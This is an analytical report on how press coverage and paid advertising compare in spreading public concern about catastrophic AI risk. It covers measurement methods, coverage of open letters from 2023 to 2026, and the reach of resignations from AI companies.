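# Press coverage versus advertising as ways of spreading concern about AI risk

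## Paid, earned and owned media, and how they can be compared

Some researchers, campaigners and donors think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a catastrophe on a similar scale, a danger they call AI risk. Those who want the public to worry about it can buy advertising, or they can do something that journalists and social media users pass on without payment, such as publishing an open letter or publicly resigning from an AI company. Campaigners have tried both, mostly in the United States, and most of the evidence on how they fared dates from after March 2023, when an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems. The two routes are hard to compare because advertisers have a record of what they spent and how many screens they reached, but a newspaper story doesn't come with those figures.

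### Three kinds of media

Marketing researchers classify media by who controls the channel. Yu and Chen (2015), in *Interplay between Social Media and Traditional Media*, use Stephen and Galak's 2012 typology. Paid media is a channel the sender pays to use, such as television advertising. Owned media is a channel the sender runs, such as a website or a social media account. Earned media is activity that somebody else generates, such as a customer, a journalist or a critic.

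Protect What's Human, a campaign for AI regulation, is a clear example of paid media. It is run by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced spending of up to $8 million, starting in five states. Cardinal & Pine (2026), a North Carolina news site, put that state's share at $1.2 million for television, streaming and online ads. The newspaper stories about the March 2023 pause letter, also an FLI project, were earned media. The YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, is owned media. Its videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

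The definitions get harder to apply when a message moves between channels, but the test is whether the sender paid for the particular piece. ControlAI sponsored an episode of SciShow, the science channel of the YouTube star Hank Green, and the episode drew 1.8 million views. It counts as paid media, even if it looks to viewers much like Green's other work. Green has also interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about extinction by AI, and that interview counts as earned media because it wasn't sponsored.

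An advertisement can also become news. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) reported the FLI campaign on the day it began, with the $8 million in the headline. The ads are paid media and the article is earned media, but the ad budget was the news, so the article would not have existed without it. Counting the article as free coverage while charging the whole budget to the ads makes advertising look worse than it was and coverage look better.

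When an employee leaves a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) and posts the reasons on a personal X account, the post starts as owned media. Reposts by strangers and newspaper reports about it are earned media. The view count under the post includes only part of this audience. According to X's *About view counts*, it excludes views of a post embedded in another website, such as a newspaper article that shows the whole resignation post.

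### From exposure to action

A message has to pass through several steps before it changes anything. *Exposure* means it appeared where a person could see it. *Attention* means the person noticed it, and perhaps watched or searched for more. *Awareness* is knowing afterwards that some people consider AI a catastrophic danger. *Concern* is how worried people tell pollsters they are. *Salience* is how high they rank the issue among all issues. *Action* is what they do about it, such as writing to a representative, giving money or voting differently.

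Advertising theorists of the 1960s called such a chain a hierarchy of effects, and public health campaigners took it up in the 1980s. *Does antibiotic awareness campaigns exposure decrease intention to demand antibiotic treatment?*, a study of parents in Western Australia, notes that the model predicts increasing difficulty in moving from awareness to behaviour. The planners of VERB, an American campaign to get children exercising, used a similar model by the psychologist William McGuire to keep their expectations modest. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model* explains that, in McGuire's model, a message loses part of its audience at every stage. As an illustration, if half the audience remained after each of the five steps following exposure, about 3% would reach the end.

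The real losses are much less regular than that. *Effectiveness of Mass Media Campaigns to Reduce Alcohol Consumption and Harm*, a systematic review, found that the share of exposed people who could recall a campaign unprompted ranged from 5.7% for a set of local bus posters to 80% for a repeated national campaign. It is also uncertain whether people go through the steps in order. Kite, Gale and colleagues (2018), in *From awareness to behaviour*, tested the chain on an Australian obesity campaign and remarked that campaigners commonly use the model but researchers have rarely tested it. The model is more useful as a list of things to measure separately than as a rule for how persuasion works.

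Concern about AI risk can be widespread while its salience stays low, and politicians mostly respond to salience. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But when they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

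A video can also get more attention than another but prompt less action. In May 2025 a little-known YouTube channel, Siliconversations, released a video made solely to get viewers to email their representatives with a tool that ControlAI had built. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, a forum post from later that year, credits it with more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per hundred views. A ControlAI collaboration with the animation channel Rational Animations reached 1.4 million views but apparently produced many fewer emails. The post has no email count for the second video, only an impression from conversations with the two organisations, so the evidence is anecdotal, but it is still a reason not to rank the two videos by views.

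### What each measure records and misses

*Article counts* record what editors published. They do not measure how many people read a story or show whether it ran on the front page. They also depend on the archive used. GDELT, a free index of world news that many researchers use, lost 1,665 consecutive fifteen-minute batches between 14 June and 2 July 2025, so a chart of AI stories from its raw data would show a false collapse of interest that June. In *ReGKG-2025*, Klimin (2026) rebuilt a sample of the missing records but recovered only about 14% of the estimated volume, and adds that the index covers a regionally biased subset of news even without the gap. *MediaGraph* (2026) acknowledges that Media Cloud, an open archive of online news, does not guarantee complete coverage over time either. Coverage in the commercial archives Factiva and LexisNexis depends on which publications they license.

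Syndication also makes press coverage harder to count, because the same Associated Press report on an open letter, printed in a hundred newspapers, could count as one story or a hundred. *Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding?* (2026), a study of war and climate coverage in six countries, removed stories with the same address or at least 90% of the same text, but only within a single outlet, so copies in different newspapers still counted. Including those copies makes sense when measuring how widely a message spread, but it overstates how many journalists took an interest.

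*Google Trends* records relative search interest. Google takes a sample of searches, divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, and scales the result so that the highest point on the chart is 100. In symbols, if $s_t$ is the number of sampled searches for the term in period $t$ and $S_t$ is the number of all sampled searches, then

$$I_t = 100 \times \frac{s_t/S_t}{\max_u \,(s_u/S_u)}$$

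A term that rises from one search in ten million to five in ten million climbs from 20 to 100 on Google Trends, and so does a term that rises from one in ten thousand to five in ten thousand, though the second involves a thousand times as many searches. The Trends website also rescales its results at every request, so separate charts can't simply be joined. An interface that Google (2025) opened to some developers keeps the scale constant between requests, but still gives no absolute numbers.

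This matters for AI risk because the relevant searches are rare. Google shows terms with very low search volume as zero and adds random noise to protect privacy, and the noise is most visible where interest is low. Trippenbach and colleagues chart worldwide searches for "AI extinction" and find a peak in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The timing makes that peak believable, but smaller fluctuations in such a series deserve little trust. Trippenbach and colleagues also call search data a limited stand-in for salience.

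*Views* count how often a post or video is displayed, under rules that differ by platform and change over time. X counts each appearance of a post on a logged-in user's screen, including repeat views and the author's own. It also shows counts on promoted posts. People with access to a post's private figures can separate promoted from organic views on X, but outsiders see one total. On YouTube, a view used to require a click or a few seconds of watching. Since 24 August 2026, YouTube (2026) has counted from the first frame, even when a video plays only because a cursor rests on its thumbnail. YouTube keeps the older measure under the name "engaged view". A million views from 2025 therefore represent more watching than a million from the autumn of 2026. Some views are also bought, as Google's *How engagement metrics are counted* confirms that views of a video as an advertisement can add to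 its public count.

*Minutes watched* correct for some of this, since a glance adds almost nothing to the total. But only the channel's owner sees the true figure, so others have to estimate it by multiplying views, video length and the share of the video that people watch. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, a forum post on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety videos, assumed a share of 33% where creators had not sent their own data. A podcaster replied that his most viewed episodes averaged 12%, which would cut the estimate for such shows by almost two thirds. Adding up minutes also treats them all as equal. Michael Dickens, a commenter quoted in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, suspects that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. Abramovitch answers that people seldom act on a one-minute clip and that longer works are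 more likely to move them, but neither side had data to settle the question.

*Poll answers* are the only one of these measures that captures concern directly. They depend on the question, since asking "how worried are you about AI?" already brings the subject up. They also rarely show what respondents have seen, and asking respondents does not reliably establish it. In one study from the alcohol review, 76% of people in the exposed group said they had seen at least one of the campaign's advertisements, but so did 39% of people in the unexposed group.

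### Extra effect per dollar

That 39% is a reason to subtract. The exposed group's 76% sounds like a triumph, but the campaign can claim at most the 37 points above the comparison group. The same goes for attention and concern, so the question about press coverage and advertising takes the form of a ratio:

$$\text{effect per dollar} = \frac{\text{outcome with the effort} - \text{outcome without it}}{\text{value of all resources used}}$$

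The *counterfactual* is the outcome without the effort, and nobody can observe it. An advertiser can approximate it by showing the ads in some places and withholding them in others. A news event that reaches the whole country at once can usually be compared only with the period before it, and other things happen in the meantime. Searches for "AI extinction" rose in August 2025, for instance, but Trippenbach and colleagues trace the rise to a much larger surge in searches about AI and suicide, after news coverage of a teenager's death. If a campaign about extinction had begun that week, its organisers could easily have taken credit for the rise. Coverage can also displace other coverage, so an open letter adds little if the reporter who writes about it would otherwise have written a different story about AI risk.

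The cost side of the ratio is just as hard to measure. Abramovitch and Chen counted unpaid work at market rates, reasoning that people could have used the time for something else. The creator Drew Spartz had spent $100,000 on videos, but they put the cost at $200,000 to include a year of his labour. They also weighted each minute for the quality of the audience, the fidelity of the message and its agreement with the funder's aims, all matters of judgement. The podcaster disputed his own estimate, using corrected viewing figures and a cost of $8,000 to arrive at 389 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, against the published 18. Abramovitch accepted that the data might contain errors but maintained that the cost was $26,000, because the podcaster had worked unpaid for weeks before the grant began.

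Press coverage has similar hidden costs. An employee who resigns in protest gives up a salary, which is a cost even though no donor pays it. Any average for open letters should also include those that no newspaper mentioned, because comparing the average advertisement with the most famous letter would overstate how well letters work.

*Average cost* is total cost divided by total effect. *Marginal cost* is the cost of the next unit of effect, and anyone deciding whether to spend more needs to know it. Suppose a campaign spends $1 million and reaches ten million people, at ten cents each. A second $1 million goes largely to people who have already seen the ads and reaches only two million new ones, at fifty cents each. The average is still under seventeen cents, which hides most of the increase. The marginal cost of press coverage may well rise faster, since a second letter that makes the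 same point is less newsworthy. Abramovitch and Chen acknowledge that they measured average costs although funders want marginal costs.

A donor can buy more advertising on any working day and choose the words, the states and the week. Coverage depends on other people's decisions, as Penn State Extension tells small businesses in its marketing advice, and those people may add things campaigners would have left out. The Philadelphia Inquirer's report on the campaigners, for example, said that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Donors can fund attempts to get coverage, such as by paying for a press officer or giving a grant to a video maker, but they can't guarantee the result. Spartz told the newspaper that one of his videos flopped until he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, after which it drew 10 million views. Even if coverage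 turns out to have been far cheaper on average, a donor still has to find out whether another dollar would produce more of it.

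## News coverage and searches after open letters, 2023 to 2026

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is dated 22 March 2023. OpenAI had launched its chatbot ChatGPT less than four months earlier and released GPT-4, a far more capable model, on 14 March. FLI asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs wouldn't agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium, as the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt recounts in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, a hostile history of that year's coverage.

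FLI put the text on its website, invited AI experts to sign and relied on famous names to interest reporters. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, quotes the Financial Times of 1 April, which reported more than a thousand signatories from universities, politics and the technology industry. Most newspapers picked the letter up around 29 March, a week after its date, so anyone measuring its effect has to choose which of those dates to treat as the start.

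In the letter that reporters covered, FLI asked whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete, and replace us", but it also brought up propaganda and lost jobs. According to Techdirt, many signers did not believe that AI threatened humanity's existence and signed to draw attention to other dangers. A prominent, accurate and sympathetic article about the letter could therefore leave its readers no more aware of catastrophic AI risk.

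The coverage also included critics. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes how AI ethics researchers reacted to this letter and to a shorter statement that followed in May. Nearly all of them objected that the organisers neglected harms AI was already causing. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, pointed out that some of the leading signatories were executives of AI companies and could have paused without anyone's permission. Archive searches count columns that ridicule a letter as well as those that endorse it, so article counts measure how much people discussed the letter, not how many readers it persuaded.

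### Coverage and searches before and after

On 8 June 2023 Nerlich searched the newspaper archive Nexis for articles containing "existential risk" and either "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found over 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. The annual numbers began to rise around 2017, six years before the pause letter. She suggests that progress in machine learning and growing ethical worries caused the rise.

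Two thousand articles in eighteen years is not many, partly because her search missed any that warned of "extinction" or "the end of humanity" without using the words "existential risk". The search does show that the press covered the subject long before 2023. But because it gives only a running total that stops in early June, it can't show how much coverage appeared in the weeks after a letter or how quickly interest fell.

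Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, have better data on the change in 2023. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, though they call it tenfold in their abstract. They searched through Google, which may favour recent articles, so the true rise could be somewhat smaller.

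They also measured how often AI articles dealt with danger. Software labelled each sentence about AI with "semantic frames", the kinds of situation its words evoke. The verb "warn", for instance, evokes the Warning frame. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the Warning frame became three times as common relative to other frames.

These figures make it possible to separate growth in coverage of AI dangers from growth in all AI coverage. If $V$ is the monthly number of AI articles and $s$ the share of them that mention danger, the number that mention danger is $R = V \times s$, and

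$$\frac{R_{\text{after}}}{R_{\text{before}}} = \frac{842}{132} \times \frac{44.8}{37.7} \approx 6.4 \times 1.2 \approx 7.6$$

The number of AI articles mentioning danger rose from about 50 a month to about 377. If the share of AI articles that did so had stayed the same, the growth in AI news alone would have raised the number to about 317. Greater emphasis on danger therefore accounts for only about 60 of the roughly 327 additional articles a month.

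Even those 60 were mostly not about extinction. The danger frames include crime, deception and weapons. Two annotators read 400 of the sentences and found that the share in which AI was the source of the danger had risen from about a third to about two thirds. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to particular abuses such as fraud. Broad or unspecified threats from AI, which would presumably include extinction, rose from about 15% of the sentences to only about 30%.

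ChatGPT probably contributed more to the boom than any letter did. On most of the 18 sites, between half and three quarters of the later articles mention it by name. Television stations were also covering the subject before FLI published its pause letter. The Columbia Journalism Review found, using GDELT's index of American television news, that stations began running stories about chatbots almost daily in roughly early 2023. Coverage was already rising steeply when the letter came out, which would have made it easier to get the letter into the news but makes its effect on coverage harder to identify.

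In the Google Trends chart by Trippenbach and colleagues, which covers August 2021 to September 2025, searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the statement of late May 2023, not with the pause letter. This search term favors the statement, which used the word "extinction". Someone who had just read about the pause letter would more naturally have searched for "AI pause" or "AI letter".

Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation", which might seem a fairer term for judging the effect of a letter that asked for a moratorium, stayed near zero until August 2025. But they plotted these searches on the same chart as searches for "AI suicide", which surged that month. Because the highest point sets the chart's scale, that surge would have flattened any modest rise in 2023. They also had a reason to read the small peaks as failures, since they argue that campaigners should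 talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Still, they are right that the search data are not evidence of lasting mass interest, whatever the scale.

### Interrupted time series

A common way to estimate a letter's effect is an interrupted time series, which uses the trend before an event to project what would have happened without it. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) applied this method to the release dates of two AI products, and its three variables would work equally well for an open letter.

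The researcher first fixes an outcome, such as the weekly number of articles that match a given search, and a date on which the effect should begin. She then fits a line to the weeks before that date, extends it past the date, and measures how far the actual numbers depart from it. A single regression can do all of this:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T_t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 P_t + \varepsilon_t$$

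Here $Y_t$ is the number of articles in week $t$. $T_t$ counts the weeks since the series began, so $\beta_1$ is the trend before the event. $D_t$ is 0 before the event and 1 from the event onwards, so $\beta_2$ is the immediate jump. $P_t$ is 0 up to the week of the event and then counts the weeks since, so $\beta_3$ is the change in the trend. The error term, $\varepsilon_t$, covers all other variation between weeks. The estimated effect $k$ weeks after the event is $\beta_2 + \beta_3 k$.

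Suppose coverage has been growing by 10 articles a week and stands at 100 in the last week before a letter. On that trend, newspapers would print 110 the following week. If they print 260, the letter's estimated effect that week is 150 articles, not 160. If that excess then shrinks by 30 a week, it is gone after five weeks, and the letter has added 150 + 120 + 90 + 60 + 30 = 450 articles.

Coverage probably falls steeply from its peak and then tails off slowly, since news seldom fades in a straight line. An exponential curve has this shape, with an excess after $k$ weeks of $A e^{-\lambda k}$, where $A$ is the excess at the peak and $\lambda$ is the rate of decay. The excess halves every $\ln 2 / \lambda$ weeks and totals $A/\lambda$. Because the total also depends on the rate of decay, the height of a peak is a poor guide to how much attention a letter got. A burst that starts at 150 extra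 articles a week and halves every week adds about 216 articles, while one that starts at 75 and halves every four weeks adds about 433.

All of this assumes that nothing else disturbed the trend, and the pause letter is close to a worst case. GPT-4 came out eight days before the date on the letter and about two weeks before most of the coverage. If the researcher includes those two weeks in the "before" period, the excitement about GPT-4 steepens the trend and makes the letter's effect look too small. If she leaves them out, she attributes GPT-4's effect to the letter. She could estimate a separate jump and slope for GPT-4, but only from about two weeks of data.

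On 29 March, as newspapers were reporting the letter, TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on AI risk, calling for a complete shutdown of advanced AI development. In weekly data, the variable $D_t$ would be identical for the article and the letter, so a regression could not separate their effects. Yudkowsky was responding to the letter, which he thought asked for too little, so some of the attention he drew should arguably be counted as an effect of the letter.

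The effects of GPT-4 and the letter also can't simply be added together. FLI named GPT-4 in its central demand, and editors would have been much less interested in a call to pause AI development in a month with no new releases. Part of the coverage needed both events, so that part can't be divided between them.

By early May it was also no longer possible to measure how interest faded on its own, because Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, and a Senate hearing followed later that month.

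A comparison series can sometimes help separate the effect of one event from the effects of others that happen at the same time. *Analyzing the "Sleeping Giants" Activism Model in Brazil* (2021) examined a campaign that urged companies to stop advertising on three Brazilian media outlets. The campaign coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed how people used the internet. The study used data on similar outlets that the campaign had not targeted to predict searches for the three outlets and engagement with them, then compared the predictions with the actual figures for 25 weeks. Because the pandemic affected both groups of outlets, this comparison could largely remove its effect. The study found no substantial change in the attention the three outlets received.

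The pause letter has no equally good comparison. The ideal would be a subject whose coverage GPT-4 affected but the letter didn't. That rules out stories about gardening, which GPT-4 didn't influence, and stories about AI regulation, which the letter probably did. Stories about AI and school homework might come closest, but if a newspaper moved its technology reporter from homework to the letter, the letter would still affect the comparison by reducing homework coverage.

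Weekly news counts also tend to resemble those of the week before, because a big story on Friday is usually still in the news on Monday. Ordinary regression assumes that the weeks are independent, so its results look more certain than they are. In the headlines study, this was a deliberate compromise because there were 350 regressions to fit. A study of one letter would not need to make it.

A simpler approach is to count only the articles that mention the letter. This excludes articles that are only about GPT-4 and would give a usable measure of how fast interest faded, but it would include articles that only replaced other AI stories. For the pause letter, this count is probably best used as an upper limit on the coverage the letter directly produced, without a precise estimate of what reporters would have written instead.

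### The one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023

Unlike FLI's letter, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement of 30 May was only 22 words long and made no specific demands. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CJR's *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023) says the statement was short because the signatories did not agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told The New York Times that he hadn't wanted to push a long menu of interventions.

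Hundreds of executives and academics signed the CAIS statement, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The New York Times broke the story under a headline that included "Risk of Extinction" and "Industry Leaders Warn". The headline contained almost the whole statement, which was probably the greatest advantage of keeping it so short. A reporter could summarize the pause letter without mentioning catastrophe, but could hardly report the CAIS statement without mentioning extinction.

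The statement still drew criticism. The Science Media Centre, a British organisation that supplies journalists with comments from scientists, circulated experts' reactions. One expert wanted people's misuse of AI to get the highest priority, and listed job losses, inequality and the concentration of power in a few technology companies. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI, also objected to the story of an AI that outgrows human intelligence.

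An interrupted time series has the same problem here as in March, and there is also a problem with the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coverage was steady at 100 articles a week in April, rose by 15 a week during May to 160, and reached 300 in the week of the statement. The statement added 200 articles if the baseline is April's level, but 125 if it is May's trend, which would have reached 175 that week. The first estimate assumes that interest in Hinton and the Senate would have disappeared immediately, and the second that it would have kept growing. Neither is very plausible, so the true figure in this example would lie between the two.

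The causes of the later coverage are no easier to sort out. Nerlich records that in early June many newspapers reported a warning from an adviser to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that AI could be powerful enough to kill many people within two years. TIME put "The End of Humanity" on its cover for 12 June. Editors may have wanted these stories because of the statement, or they may have wanted all of them because millions of people had started using chatbots the previous winter.

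The search data are stronger evidence of an effect for this statement than for any other letter, because ordinary AI news was unlikely to make people search for "AI extinction" in that particular week. But searches rose from a very low base, and the increase didn't carry over to later events. Trippenbach and colleagues note that the Bletchley Park summit, a British government meeting on the dangers of advanced AI held five months later, in November 2023, had little effect on the same searches. They don't calculate how quickly searches fell after the May peak.

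### Later letters

FLI published another open letter on 22 October 2025, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported in its newsletter that more than 50,000 people had signed, and called them the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right. CAIS is an ally of FLI, not a neutral judge, but its description of the range of signatories is fair.

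Reporters led with the celebrities. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex first, then Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump, and Hinton fourth. The article appeared at 12:01 a.m. in New York, a typical time for an embargo to expire, so FLI had very likely briefed reporters in advance. According to the Center for AI Safety newsletter, a broad range of outlets covered the statement, and the policy writer Dean Ball and others objected that it lacked detail about how a ban would work. People made similar criticisms of the pause letter, which was far longer, so adding detail may not do much to prevent them.

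By 29 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter urging the American government to slow AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up. MediaPost's *AI Innovators Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026) shows how a trade publication can reframe such a message for its industry. MediaPost covers advertising, and its headline presented the slowdown as a possible problem for advertisers. The article counts as earned media, but a reader could come away mainly worried about the ad business.

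On 18 November 2026 CAIS organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported it under the headline *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, and the organisers counted over 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Anthropic went public on 19 November, which gave business reporters a reason to mention the statement. It also makes a before-and-after comparison close to worthless, since any search for "Anthropic" that week would return mostly articles about the share sale. A few weeks is too short to judge how long interest lasted.

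There is no sign that an open letter fails merely because others came before it. The May 2023 statement came only two months after the pause letter and made a related point, so it should have done worse if journalists' fatigue with repetition had been the main influence. Yet searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the statement, and even allowing for the bias in that search term, nothing in the data suggests a collapse in interest. The superintelligence statement also received plenty of coverage, two and a half years after FLI's pause letter.

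The organisers never really tested repetition, though, because nobody sent out the same demand with the same names twice. Each letter gave journalists new signatories: first Musk and a thousand experts, then the heads of the AI companies, then a prince and a populist, then the companies' own staff. The demand also changed, from a pause to a ranking of priorities, then a prohibition, a government slowdown and a verdict on one company. Coverage may have held up only because the organisers understood that it would fade without something new.

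Earlier letters give a rough idea of how much coverage famous signatories can attract by themselves. Nerlich describes one from 2015, in which Stephen Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists warned against a military AI arms race, and one from 2017, in which Musk and 115 other specialists called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Newspapers reported both, but her whole British collection, from 2007 to June 2023, contains only about 200 articles, so neither letter can have prompted a large number of stories about existential risk. Hawking was at least as famous as anyone who signed in 2023, which suggests that timing mattered a great deal, although the comparison is inexact because the earlier letters were about weapons. By 2023 readers had chatbots on their phones, so a warning about AI seemed relevant to them even without a signatory like Hawking.

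The comparison also leaves out letters that no newspaper reported, so these five cases are better evidence of what successful letters have in common than of the chance that the next letter will succeed.

### Whether talk of extinction faded in 2024 and 2025

People on both sides of the argument often say that talk of extinction peaked in 2023 and then faded. Search data partly support this. Interest in "AI extinction" did not return to its May 2023 peak on its own, and the rise in August 2025 came from news about AI and suicide. But Trippenbach and colleagues describe the whole series, from 2021 to 2025, as uneven growth from a very low base, so searches had fallen from one exceptional week but not from their level before ChatGPT.

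Television offers only indirect evidence. The GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (13 April 2024) reported that the company had largely dropped out of television coverage. Some of the decline was probably due to the end of the dispute over its chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the board had dismissed and reinstated in November 2023. Counting mentions of one company also can't show what reporters were saying about extinction. But if television was covering AI in general much less that spring, reporters would have had fewer occasions to mention extinction, whatever they thought of it.

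The trend in print went the other way. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, counted Wall Street Journal articles that contained at least one term for AI and at least one word for risk or uncertainty. They made up 0.31% of the newspaper's articles in 2016 and 7.70% in 2025, and the share rose especially sharply after 2022. This is evidence against the claim that the press lost interest in the dangers of AI after 2023.

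The search was very loose, which partly explains this. Shen's list of risk words has 139 forms, including "fear" and "crisis", and an article about an AI company's uncertain profits would qualify. To see what the articles were about, she used software to sort their vocabulary into 18 topics and read 20 typical articles from each. She dropped four topics in which fewer than five of the 20 articles discussed any harm from AI, then compared the remaining 14 with a standard list of seven kinds of AI risk. There were matches for misinformation, misuse, privacy and security, and economic and environmental harm. None of the 14 topics matched the category for the safety and failures of AI systems themselves, which would include an AI beyond human control.

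The Wall Street Journal did mention extinction. One headline in the collection reports that a "godfather of AI" remains as concerned as ever about it. But the method only picks up themes large enough to form a topic, and extinction evidently never became one in ten years of articles that mention AI together with risk. Most of the growth that Shen found was in other worries.

Studies in other countries had similar results. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential threats in 9.0% of a sample of European articles on AI risks, while 52.2% dealt with risks to society. Among other regions, only the Middle East put as much emphasis on existential threats. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) classified Swedish articles published after ChatGPT's launch. Articles about short-term risks increased most, those about long-term risks increased modestly, and the majority made no central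 argument about risk. Extinction was a minority subject even at the supposed peak of its coverage, so that coverage had less room to fall than the usual account implies.

Much of the disagreement may come from people measuring different things. Suppose that extinction comes up in 10% of 1,000 AI articles in one year and in 5% of 3,000 two years later. The number of articles mentioning it has risen from 100 to 150, while its share of AI coverage has halved. A campaigner who counts articles would rightly say that the message is spreading, while a critic who reads the technology pages every day would rightly say that it's fading. In 2024 and 2025, the number of articles mentioning extinction most likely rose while their share fell, because AI coverage of every kind was growing so fast, but the published figures don't include the two counts needed to confirm this.

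Anyone with access to Media Cloud or GDELT could produce these figures. They would need to choose a fixed list of outlets, count all their AI stories each week from 2022 onwards, count separately those that mention human extinction, and read a few hundred to see how many treat the idea seriously. They would also need to choose the search terms carefully, because FLI's demand in October 2025 was about "superintelligence", not "extinction". If they searched only for the terms used in May 2023, the subject would appear to fade even if campaigners had only changed what they called it.

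## Resignations from AI companies compared by reach

A single employee can leave an AI company in protest and post the reasons online the same day, whereas an open letter needs an organiser and signatories. The reach of these resignations varies greatly. Four well-known cases are Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023, Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in February and September 2026.

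### Four resignations

Hinton had by far the highest standing. He helped develop the methods behind modern AI and later won a Nobel Prize. He explained his departure in an interview with The New York Times. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton had once thought general AI was decades away and was now shortening his estimate. Because he went to a newspaper, his warning has no view count to compare with the others.

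Leike co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned the same month. Lichtenberg thinks that much of the public saw both departures as a continuation of a boardroom quarrel.

Sharma had built and led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team. He wrote in a letter posted on X that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, and that he hoped to study poetry. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* (2026) called the warning cryptic.

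Coxon, 27, was the most junior of the four and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, rather than on safety. In seven posts on X on 8 September, he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

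### The view counts

Lichtenberg reports 6.1 million views for Leike's post but doesn't date the count. If he looked it up for his article, the post had been up for more than two years. He reports about 1 million views for Sharma's letter in its first 48 hours, while The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* reports more than 7 million. Both figures may be right, since The Deep Dive doesn't say when it took its count. But its reporter wrote that Sharma had resigned "Monday", which suggests the article appeared that same week. The letter would then have gained six million views within days of a fairly slow start. The safest estimate for Sharma's letter is about a million views after two days and probably several million in the end.

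The discrepancy affects the comparison with Coxon. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a detailed blog post, calculates that Coxon got 28 times as many views as Leike, and lists Sharma's 1 million beside Coxon's 169 million. But Sharma's figure covers only 48 hours, while Coxon's covers more than four days. After about 48 hours, Coxon had 159 million views, or about 159 times Sharma's total. If The Deep Dive's figure is right, Coxon's eventual total was only about 24 times Sharma's, and Sharma got more views than Leike. Coxon is far ahead either way, but it is uncertain whether Leike or Sharma came second.

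The conflicting totals for Coxon are easier to reconcile, because reporters checked the counter at different times. Two Axios articles reported figures on 9 September: *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave over 110 million, and *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) gave over 115 million that evening. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, reported 159 million the next evening. Geudens (2026), in *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'*, embedded the post on 12 September, when its counter showed 167 million, and paddo saw 169 million the following morning. About two thirds of those 169 million views came in the first day and 94% within 49 hours.

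Several writers reported these views as a number of people or accounts. In *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) wrote for the Associated Press that the posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight". She repeated the claim the next day in a longer version, *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026). Lichtenberg wrote of over 100 million accounts. Goertzel (2026) wrote in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that more than a hundred million people had read the post.

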